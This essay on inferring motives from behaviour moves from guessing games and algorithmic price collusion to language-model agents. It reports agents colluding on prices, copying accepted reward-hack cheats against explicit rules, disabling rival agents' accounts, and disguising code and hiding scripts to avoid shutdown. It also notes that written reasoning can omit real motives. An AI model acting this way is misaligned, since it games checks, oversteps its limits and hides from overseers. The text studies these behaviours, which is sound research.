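Beliefs about others can also make a person look less intelligent than she is. In the number-guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A level-1 player assumes the others choose at random, which would make their average about 50, so she picks about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33, so she picks 22. Further steps of this reasoning lead towards 0, the Nash equilibrium.

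Researchers often use the chosen number to measure how many steps a person can reason. But someone who can reason ten steps ahead should still pick 33 if she expects the others to choose at random. Picking 0 would indicate more steps of reasoning but would probably lose her the prize.

Agranov and colleagues tested this by changing the opponents. They had 275 undergraduates play in groups of eight, for a prize of $10. Some played against each other. Others played against seven economics graduate students trained in such games, who had already made their choices. A third set played against seven computers, and knew that the computers chose at random.

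| Opponents | Players | Average choice | Median choice | Chose 30 to 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other undergraduates** | 91 | 35.1 | 33 | 25% |
| **Graduate students** | 99 | 28.6 | 27 | 20% |
| **Computers** | 85 | 34.3 | 33 | 49% |

The computers leave no doubt about what to expect from the others. The best choice x is slightly below 33, because the player's own number counts towards the average:

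x = 2/3 × (7 × 50 + x)/8, so x = 700/22 ≈ 31.8.

Everyone who can reason one or more steps should choose about this number. About half of the players chose a number between 30 and 37, so in this game the deepest thinkers were indistinguishable from level-1 players. The other half missed the best choice even though they knew how the computers would choose, so mistaken expectations probably don't explain their choices. Ten per cent of undergraduates chose a number below 1 when playing against graduate students, but none did when playing against other undergraduates.

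These comparisons are between different people. To see whether individuals changed their choices, Agranov and colleagues had another 54 students choose a number for each of eight groups, ranging from seven computers to seven graduate students. About 43 per cent lowered their number as graduate students replaced computers, and never raised it. Their average choice fell from 34.3 against seven computers to 16.2 against seven graduate students. By the usual measure, the same students went from one step of reasoning to between two and three.

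The choice of 16.2 is the best response if the graduates pick about 25 on average, by the same calculation as for the computers. These students therefore seem to have expected the graduates to use about two steps of reasoning. (Agranov and colleagues report an expected choice of 14.8, which doesn't fit their formula for the best response.)

Another 44 per cent of students moved their numbers up and down without a clear pattern, averaging around 45 whoever their opponents were. Changing their beliefs about others did not make their choices look more sophisticated. For these students, a poor choice probably did reflect poor reasoning, or too little interest in a small prize.

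The remaining students are harder to interpret, particularly the 9 per cent who gave the same number in every row, on average 31.6. They dealt with the computers almost perfectly. They may have been unable to reason a second step, they may have thought graduate students would do no better than computers, or they may not have thought a second step worth the effort. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) models people as if they weighed the effort of another step against what it might earn them, and separates this from people's beliefs about how far an opponent can reason. If effort holds people back, a larger prize should change their choices even when the opponents stay the same.

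## Do AI agents' actions show strategy or poor learning?

An experimenter who wants to know why a computer program acts as it does can save its state, change one thing and run it again, which isn't possible with a student who picks the same number against every opponent. Researchers still disagree, though, about why programs that set prices often charge so much. The programs may have learned that a price cut leads to a price war, or they may never have discovered that undercutting would be profitable.

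### A market run by two programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two programs set the prices of two competing firms. Each firm pays 1 to make a unit. Customers choose between firm 1, firm 2 and buying nothing by the softmax rule, so at prices p₁ and p₂ firm 1 sells to a share

q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

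of them and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate what the firms would earn if these were the only two prices:

| | Firm 2: high price | Firm 2: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: high price** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
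| **Firm 1: low price** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the low price earns more in any single round. Over many rounds, a firm may earn more by keeping its price high if a cut would start a price war.

Calvano and colleagues' programs choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. They use *Q-learning*, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated Q values. The state s is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 225 states and 3,375 entries in the table. When a program charges price a in state s, earns profit π and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

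new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α[π + β max Q(s′,a′)].

The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment and the discount factor β is 0.95. Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and earn 0.32 a round, which is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.4 if it continues forever. One program's estimate for undercutting is 6.5, so it tries that. It earns 0.36 and lands in a price war, a state worth 6. Its estimate falls to

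0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 6) ≈ 6.43,

and after a second try to 6.38, so it goes back to the high price. The program now avoids price wars, but nothing in its table represents a rival who might retaliate. It is like Carla avoiding stag hunts with limping partners because earlier ones went badly.

At first the programs pick prices at random, and they do so less and less often as training goes on. A session ends when neither program's choices have changed for 100,000 rounds, which usually takes several hundred thousand rounds or more. Calvano and colleagues then measure the *profit gain*,

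Δ = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In their main experiment it averaged 0.85.

### The forced price cut

A high profit gain does not show that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. Den Boer and colleagues point out that two firms that always charged the monopoly price would score 1, even though neither would respond to a price cut.

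Calvano and colleagues tested for a threat of retaliation by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round while the other followed its learned strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

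Other results suggested punishment too. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further, which would be odd if they were only drifting back to their earlier prices. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which made a future price war matter much less, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, also gained little.

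den Boer and colleagues show that the same pattern can come from strategies that are not an equilibrium. In their two-price example, firm 1 charges the low price only after a round in which it alone did so. Firm 2 also charges the low price only after a round in which firm 1 alone did so. If an experimenter forces firm 1 to cut once, both firms charge the low price in the next round and the high price after that. Firm 1 earns 0.368 + 0.95 × 0.223 ≈ 0.58 over the two rounds, when it could have had 0.66. This looks like a punishment that works. But firm 1 never reacts to a cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.338. It keeps its price high only because it has not found this out.

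When den Boer and colleagues trained programs in the two-price market, both firms ended up charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time. But only about 43 per cent of sessions ended in an equilibrium in which the firms punish price cuts. In most of those sessions, both firms had learned *win-stay lose-shift*, keeping the same price after a good result and switching after a bad one. The most successful programs in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also learned this rule.

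Win-stay lose-shift makes it especially hard to separate strategy from a reaction to failure. A firm following this rule drops whatever has just failed, and it needs to know only its own last price and profit. But if both firms follow it, a firm that undercuts sets off a round of low prices and loses money overall. The rule therefore works as a punishment for undercutting even if neither firm's program predicts anything. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) found that programs can even learn schemes that ignore the rival's actions, in which a program that cuts its price punishes itself. So a regulator can't rule out such schemes by checking that a program never sees its rivals' prices.

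### Collusion by mistake

Abada and Lambin (2020) trained programs to operate batteries in an electricity market and suggested a different reason for high prices. The programs may not have experimented enough to learn how to compete.

The two-price table shows how this can happen. Suppose neither program remembers past prices, and both happen to switch between high and low at about the same times. Each then mostly earns 0.338 at the high price and 0.223 at the low price, so it estimates that the high price is better. But the low price would earn more whichever price the other program chose. A program can learn this only by trying the low price repeatedly while the other keeps its price high. If experimentation fades too soon, that may never happen often enough.

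*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) shows mathematically that such programs do not learn to cooperate if they keep experimenting at a constant rate, but may never learn to compete if they cut back on experimenting too quickly. In the paper's simulated markets where programs could remember the previous round, they cooperated less when they still made 10 per cent of their choices at random at the end of training than when they made 0.1 per cent at random. More sophisticated learning programs consistently earned more than the Q-learners they played against, which is hard to reconcile with the Q-learners posing an effective threat to retaliate.

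This theory also has to explain why prices fall after a forced cut. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishment to programs that experiment at the same time and are slow to revise what they learned then. A calculation by den Boer and colleagues makes this plausible: the best price against a rival who picks prices at random is about 1.58. A program in a state it has rarely visited since early training may still charge close to that, and an observer would mistake the drop from 1.78 to about 1.58 for retaliation. Calvano and colleagues observed a similar price, 1.54.

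If so, any surprise should cause the same drop. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises also set off price wars, and that programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from those too. A reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), calls the response to price rises puzzling but not a refutation, since some textbook punishment strategies also respond to departures in either direction.

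Calvano and colleagues accept that some high prices are mistakes, and propose ways to recognise them. Together with the tests their critics use, these give an observer several things to look for:

| What the experimenter does | If a threat keeps prices high | If incomplete learning does |
|---|---|---|
| **Removes the memory of past prices** | prices fall | prices may stay high |
| **Makes future profits nearly worthless** | prices fall | prices may stay high |
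| **Trains with more experimenting** | prices stay high | prices fall |
| **Computes the most profitable departure from the learned strategy** | it gains nothing | it may gain a lot |

The first three tests have given mixed results. In a market with identical products, Calvano and colleagues found that memoryless programs priced almost exactly at cost if they had experimented at random. The programs settled on high prices if their estimates all started far too high, which makes a program try each price only until it earns less than estimated. Lambin reports that memoryless programs also charge more than the competitive price in the 2020 market. Calvano and colleagues had found the same there, but the gain was only slightly more than the coarse list of prices would produce by itself.

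Two studies increased agents' experimenting in different ways. When Abada and colleagues left more of it in place at the end of training, cooperation fell. Calvano and colleagues instead made it fade to zero more slowly, and profits tended to be higher.

### The most profitable deviation

The last test in the table is the most direct, because a threat works only if no departure is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran it on 1,024 pairs of trained programs with learning switched off. They first reproduced the original pattern. After a forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old level or cycle in 98 per cent. A forced price rise produced the same kind of drop in 960 pairs.

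The return to high prices was weak evidence of forgiveness. In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 possible price combinations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned there after any disturbance.

A single forced price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs of programs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the best response to each program's fixed strategy, which could involve a series of price changes. This response raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more.

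Calvano and colleagues had reported much smaller losses. About half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and on average the programs fell short of the best response by 0.2 per cent. But that figure is the loss from one imperfect choice followed by perfect play. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss repeated every round adds up to 20 times as much, or about 4 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams trained their programs.

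Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs with partners from other training runs. Prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on an index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. This counts against the idea that each program has its own rule for punishing price cuts. It doesn't by itself show poor learning, since a strategy that works with a familiar partner can fail with one that learned a different convention. Stronger evidence against strategy is that the programs undercut an opponent that responds to a single price cut by charging a low price forever.

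On this evidence, these programs charge high prices mostly because they have not found the better strategy, and the forced price cut does not show that a threat keeps their prices high. That conclusion depends on knowing what the programs were supposed to maximise, because an observer who assumes the wrong objective will count sound choices as mistakes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies programs trained to maximise their average profit, and notes that judging them by discounted losses is not entirely fair.

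### Language models that set prices

Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with no prior knowledge, a language model has been trained on text about price wars before it sets its first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set each firm's prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. In every round, each model was given the history of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that a computer was running the other firm. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not suggest avoiding price wars or punishing anyone.

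Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts. The first repeated that profit was what mattered. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level, but the first led to much higher prices and brought profits close to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 also charged high prices in a later check. Since both prompts set the same goal, an observer who saw only the prices could easily mistake a difference in wording for a difference in what the firms wanted. Some sessions with the first prompt ended above the monopoly price, where both firms would have earned more by charging less, so good strategy cannot fully explain those prices.

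When one firm cut its price, the other tended to follow, and the effect faded over several rounds. The second firm could be punishing the cut, or it could be unsure of demand and treating its rival's price as a clue to what customers will pay.

The models' notes provide more evidence. Of their 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset sessions to an early round and replaced a model's notes with a warning against price wars taken from another session. They repeated this with three warnings, for both firms, in 42 sessions and at 12 rounds. The models then set substantially higher prices.

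A written concern about price wars can cause high prices. It is less clear how much it raised prices in the original sessions, because fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned this concern.

High prices also persisted when Fish and colleagues told the models to discount future profits. This result would count against the price-war explanation if the discounting were steep enough. In Calvano and colleagues' version of the market, the threat of a permanent price war can sustain monopoly prices at discount factors as low as about 0.4. Announcing the number of rounds would be another useful test, since nobody can retaliate after the last one.

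In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight Claude agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This is much better evidence of anticipation than a series of prices, because the agent stated its prediction before any price war had happened. Without a channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating. In these two cases, an observer has only prices and quantities to interpret.

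If several language model agents change their behaviour at once, an observer can't conclude that any of them predicted or reacted to the others, a problem that rarely arises with people. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which hurt them all. Anthropic explains such conformity by noting that copies of one model tend to act alike when they have similar information.

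### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents could see of each other's work. The agents were language models solving programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that returned the incorrect answer specified in the test. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, because the agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

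Vaid ran 17 experiments, mostly with gpt-5.6-luna. Seven per cent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

There are at least three ways to explain this. The agents may have inferred from the accepted cheat that cheating was allowed after all. They may have wanted to pass all along, and learned from the label that cheating would work. Or they may simply have picked up a method from the code. Vaid changed the record in several ways to see what mattered:

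| Change to a record showing an accepted cheat | Model | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels removed** | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 88% |
| **Explanation of how acceptance works removed** | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 81% |
| **Line added: an audit reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater** | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| **Header added: the record is for information only** | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 80% |
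| **Note added: the test is known to be faulty** | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |

The method matters. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat copied it. But the method explains only part of the cheating. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. And 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, even though they saw no cheat.

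Vaid thinks that labelling a cheat as accepted acts as permission. Some evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, supports this. Vaid scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity when told that cheating was permitted. The score was 0.49 when the model saw a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label, though the margins of error overlap.

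The experiments on labels do not show whether the agents responded to permission or to payoff. The sentence that led 30 lone agents to cheat describes what the system accepts, not what the rules allow. An agent would cheat if it read this sentence as permission, but also if it cared about acceptance and not about the rule. The audit line has the same problem, because agents could learn from it both that the cheat was wrong and that it would reduce their payoff.

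Two other results suggest that the agents had not just misunderstood the rule. Telling gpt-4.1 that the record was only for information made little difference, though it should have weakened any impression that cheating was allowed. In another experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and restated the rule. After this warning, only 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if the system had accepted it. They may have trusted the system over a teammate and inferred that the cheat was allowed. A better test would have the system itself announce that the rule still applies to code it has accepted.

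Vaid also tested whether seeing an accepted cheat had a lasting effect. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect depended on what was in the conversation, so an observer should hesitate to call it a new and stable preference.

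By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It may have a stronger preference for following the rule, or be less inclined to treat a label as permission. Vaid mentions another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

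Experimenters can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving the agents their goals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and let the agents work for four hours.

The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Some disguised their own code as another agent's. Each was trying to finish its own rewrite, which the others' work kept undoing, and they intended to lock each other out so that they could finish. Nobody had given them the goal of hurting each other, but anyone who saw only these actions would probably conclude that they wanted to.

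The agents misread each other in the same way. Anthropic reports that every model it tested quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions, then apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a person to decide. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

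An assigned goal still does not fully describe an agent's preferences. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a contest to find the fastest version, and the losers gave up the languages they had been told to use. An agent that cared only about completing its assignment would have had little reason to honour the result. Something besides the instruction must have affected these agents' actions, such as a reluctance to leave the software unusable.

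### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can include considerations that a record of their commands could not show, though it may not directly reveal their motives. For example, one Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other agents' access and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues".

But written reasoning is also behaviour shaped by training, and Vaid cites research showing that it can leave out the actual causes of what a model does. If the reasoning affects a model's reward, training can also teach the model to keep a motive out of it. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments gave the teammate's acceptance as their reason for cheating, but Vaid relies more on the experiments with labels, which changed the supposed cause and measured the result.

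Statements about plans are easier to check than statements about motives. For example, an Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it would give its script a random, innocent-looking name so that other agents could not shut it down. An observer can look for that script, but would have no comparable file to look for if the agent had written that it was acting to protect the users.

Fish and colleagues' method goes further because it tests whether the text has any effect. If replacing a model's notes changes its prices, the notes partly determine those prices. The test does not show that the notes contain all the reasons, because a model may act on considerations that it never writes down. Fish and colleagues considered having the models report their own strategies, but cite evidence that current models do this unreliably.

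A model's written reasoning is most useful when it implies behavior that the observer has not yet seen. If a model writes that it is keeping its price high to avoid a price war, it should lower the price once it learns that its rival can no longer respond. If it doesn't, avoiding a price war was probably not its reason for keeping the price high.

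## What if the agent acts with the observer in mind?

A person who knows that someone will draw conclusions from her actions may choose them partly for that reason. A shopper may hide how much she wants something, and a cook who is teaching may wash her hands more conspicuously than she would alone. For both of them,

value of an action = its direct payoff + the payoff from what the observer does after seeing it.

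An agent has a reason to hide her preferences from an observer who would use them against her, and to teach them to one who would use them to help her. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) handles both cases by training artificial agents with a bonus or a penalty for how much their actions reveal about their goals. In both cases, the agent's actions depend on what she believes about the observer, so the observer has to infer that belief as well as her preferences.

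### When any choice fits any preference

Suppose a woman likes political blog a best, but knows that a company records what she reads. She may read blog b instead because she would rather the company did not learn her politics. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, assume that she has a fixed ranking of the blogs and always prefers to reveal less. They prove that, under these assumptions, any choices are compatible with any ranking, even if the observer decides which blogs to offer her.

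They also propose a stricter model, in which choosing x over y costs her v(x,y) because of what it reveals. She picks the option x with the highest value of

u(x) − Σ v(x,y),

where the sum runs over the options she passes over. Data can contradict this model. Suppose she picks b when offered only a and b, but picks a when the company adds c, and also when it adds d instead. Each addition moves her towards a, and in this model such effects add up, so she can't go back to b when the company adds both.

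Even with this model, an observer cannot tell which blog she likes best. If passing over blog a lowers her utility by 3, whatever she reads instead, she chooses exactly as if she liked a by 3 more and faced no such penalty. An observer learns more from people who do not know he is watching, so, as Cummings and colleagues point out, he has a reason not to tell them.

### Acting alike on purpose

In a *pooling equilibrium*, agents with different preferences act alike, so the observer can't tell from their actions which kind of agent they are. Suppose Nora, the baker, has a new customer, Iris, who may buy one cake this week and one next week. Iris is either keen, and values each cake at 10, or casual, and values each at 6. Nora thinks the two are equally likely. This week's price is 8, and next week Nora can set a new price for Iris.

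If a keen Iris buys this week, she gains 2. But only a keen customer would pay 8, so Nora will charge her 10 next week and Iris will gain nothing more. If Iris refuses, Nora can't tell her from a casual customer. Nora can then charge 6, which either kind would pay, or 10, which only a keen one would pay, bringing in 5 on average. Nora charges 6, and a keen Iris gains 4. A keen Iris therefore refuses this week, just as a casual one does.

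An observer who ignored next week would conclude from the refusal that Iris values a cake at less than 8. An observer who understands the game learns nothing from it and still thinks she is as likely to be keen as casual. Clifton's two responders were also impossible to tell apart, but neither was imitating the other. Iris, by contrast, would have bought the cake if Nora were not going to use the information.

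Pooling fails if Nora initially thinks Iris is more than 60 per cent likely to be keen, because she would then charge 10 even after a refusal, and refusing would not help Iris. But if all keen customers bought the first cake, a refusal would prove that Iris was casual, and Nora would charge 6. In equilibrium, keen customers therefore buy only some of the time. If Nora is initially 80 per cent sure that Iris is keen, keen customers buy with probability 0.625, and a refusal lowers Nora's estimate to 60 per cent. A refusal is then evidence that Iris is casual, but weaker evidence than if keen customers always bought.

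### Followers who act as if they had other payoffs

Iris had to hide only one fact for one week, but an agent that interacts with an observer for longer can act consistently as if it had a different set of preferences. Game theorists have studied this in *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can work out her best commitment by trying strategies and watching how he responds.

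Suppose Nora invites Omar to run a market stall with her. One of them takes each day's profit of 1, and Nora commits to how often it will be her. Omar also has another job, which pays him 0.2 a day. This is an example from Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, with a story added. Nora's payoff comes first:

| | Omar joins | Omar keeps his other job |
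|---|---|---|
| **Nora takes the profit** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.2 |
| **Omar takes the profit** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.2 |

If Nora takes the profit on a share x of the days, joining is worth 1 − x to Omar. If Omar acts honestly, he joins as long as x is at most 0.8, so Nora learns to set x at 0.8 and he gets 0.2. If he instead acts as if his other job paid 0.9, he refuses whenever x is above 0.1, so Nora learns to set x at only 0.1 and he gets 0.9.

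Nora can't catch him by checking whether his responses are consistent, because a man with a better job would respond in exactly the same way. Birmpas and colleagues prove that this holds in general. By responding according to a consistent set of false payoffs, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her *maximin* payoff, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever he does. A computer can find these false payoffs in polynomial time.

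The follower cannot push the leader below her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does. Nora's is 0, so Omar can take almost everything. If she earned 0.3 elsewhere whenever he stayed away, he could get no more than 0.7.

The result also assumes a lot about both players. Omar has to know Nora's payoffs and realise that she is learning from him. While she learns, he has to turn down offers he would like to accept, and his payoff in the theory includes only what he gets afterwards. If Nora offers him half the profit, he loses 0.3 each day he refuses. Nora has to rely entirely on his responses, because the deception would fail if she found out what his other job really paid.

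### Making honesty pay

Nora would also do better if she allowed for the possibility of deception. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, show how a leader can do this when the follower is one of a few known types. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas each day, and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be a specialist, who mainly wants the animals in area 1, or a generalist, who values both areas equally. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ranger, the specialist and the generalist, in that order:

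| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranger patrols area 1** | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| **Ranger patrols area 2** | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

The ranger does best against a known specialist by patrolling area 1 on 75 per cent of days. The specialist then expects 0 from either area, and the ranger gets 0.5 if he attacks area 1. (Gan and colleagues assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, since she can usually ensure this with a tiny change of strategy.) The ranger does best against a known generalist by patrolling each area half the time, which gives her and the generalist 0 each. The specialist gains by acting like a generalist, because he averages 1 by attacking area 1 under the even patrol. Both types then act alike, and the ranger gets 0 from each.

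The ranger can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against apparent generalists. A real generalist then prefers to attack area 2. A specialist must do the same to keep up the pretence, which gives him −1/3 on average, so he does better to behave honestly and get 0. The ranger does 0.005 worse against generalists but again gets almost 0.5 against specialists, so her average rises from 0 to about 0.2475.

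This works only if the specialist has to keep pretending. If he can go back to attacking area 1 once the ranger has settled on a patrol, he gets 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave that case to later work. They also show that, unless P = NP, no fast method can reliably come close to the best such policy when there are many types. The problem becomes manageable if the leader may choose at random between whole plans and uses only policies that make honesty every type's best choice.

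Deception may also do less harm than these examples suggest. In games with random payoffs, Gan and colleagues found that a leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually lost little, though she lost more when there were many possible follower types. Deception can even leave both players better off. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the leader moves first, the follower can get her to cooperate by convincing her that he likes mutual cooperation.

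Another remedy is a *costly signal*, an action that the wrong kind of agent would lose too much by imitating. Suppose this week's cake is for a party, so it is worth 14 to a keen Iris but still 6 to a casual one. If a keen Iris refuses it at a price of 8, she gives up a gain of 6 to save only 4 next week, so she buys it. A refusal therefore shows that Iris is casual. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, a degree shows employers that someone is able, even if she learned nothing useful, because studying is harder for less able people.

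A costly signal stops separating keen customers from casual ones if the keen ones gain enough by imitating it. If Nora will sell Iris two more cakes after the party instead of one, a keen Iris saves 8 by seeming casual, so she refuses the party cake just as a casual Iris would. Nora also has to know what the party cake is worth to each kind of customer, which is close to what she was trying to find out.

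When many people report what they want, the rule for combining their reports can reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose five flatmates want the heating at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 26 degrees. If they set it to the average of their reports, the flatmate who wants 26 can get it by reporting 52. If they use the median, the middle report, the setting stays at 20 however much she exaggerates.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a common way of training AI systems, in which the system learns what to do from people's feedback. They show that with existing methods, a single person who misreports her preferences can badly distort the result. But any method that makes it impossible to gain by lying will, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people. Their own method uses a median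 and only approximately removes the incentive to lie. Given suitable data, its results approach those of the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow.

### Showing and doing

An agent who wants the observer to understand her has the opposite aim, but she also has to predict what the observer will infer. Suppose there are two cafés, one ahead to the left of a walker and one ahead to the right. She wants the one on the left, and can reach it equally fast by going left and then ahead, or ahead and then left. Either route is fine if she only wants coffee, but if she also wants to show a friend where she is going, she should start by going left, because a walker heading for the other café would also go ahead.

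Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, turn this into a formula. Someone who is only doing a task follows the softmax rule. The observer uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal, given what she does. Someone who is showing the task chooses an action with a probability proportional to

P(true goal | action)^c,

where c measures how hard she tries to be clear.

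Say that a walker who is only doing the task starts left, ahead and right with probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent if she wants the left café, and 10, 45 and 45 per cent if she wants the right one. An observer with no prior opinion becomes 82 per cent sure of the left café if she goes left, and stays at 50 per cent if she goes ahead. With c = 4, a walker who is showing him the left café therefore goes left about 88 per cent of the time and ahead about 12 per cent. (Ho and colleagues apply the formula to whole routes instead of first steps.)

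People do something similar. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Those who had to show a partner the goal took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. The first group did this even though reaching the goal by any route would have revealed where it was.

In another experiment, the grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty when stepped on. People who only had to finish took efficient routes. People who were showing a partner which colours were safe made detours over safe tiles and walked back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

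An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task, inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were only doing. This is encouraging for an observer who doesn't know that someone is teaching, but Ho and colleagues had ruled out an obvious mistake by not letting the algorithm give any colour a positive value. Without that restriction, it might have inferred from the walking back and forth that people enjoyed stepping on orange tiles.

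### A game with a shared goal

In the formula for showing, the agent's only aim is to be clear. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a person would want to be clear. In its model, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Both therefore gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, although neither teaching nor learning is an aim in itself.

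In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's production after losing 0.02 on her own.

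In the best solution of this game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed she was ignoring the robot would infer that θ was exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as possible.

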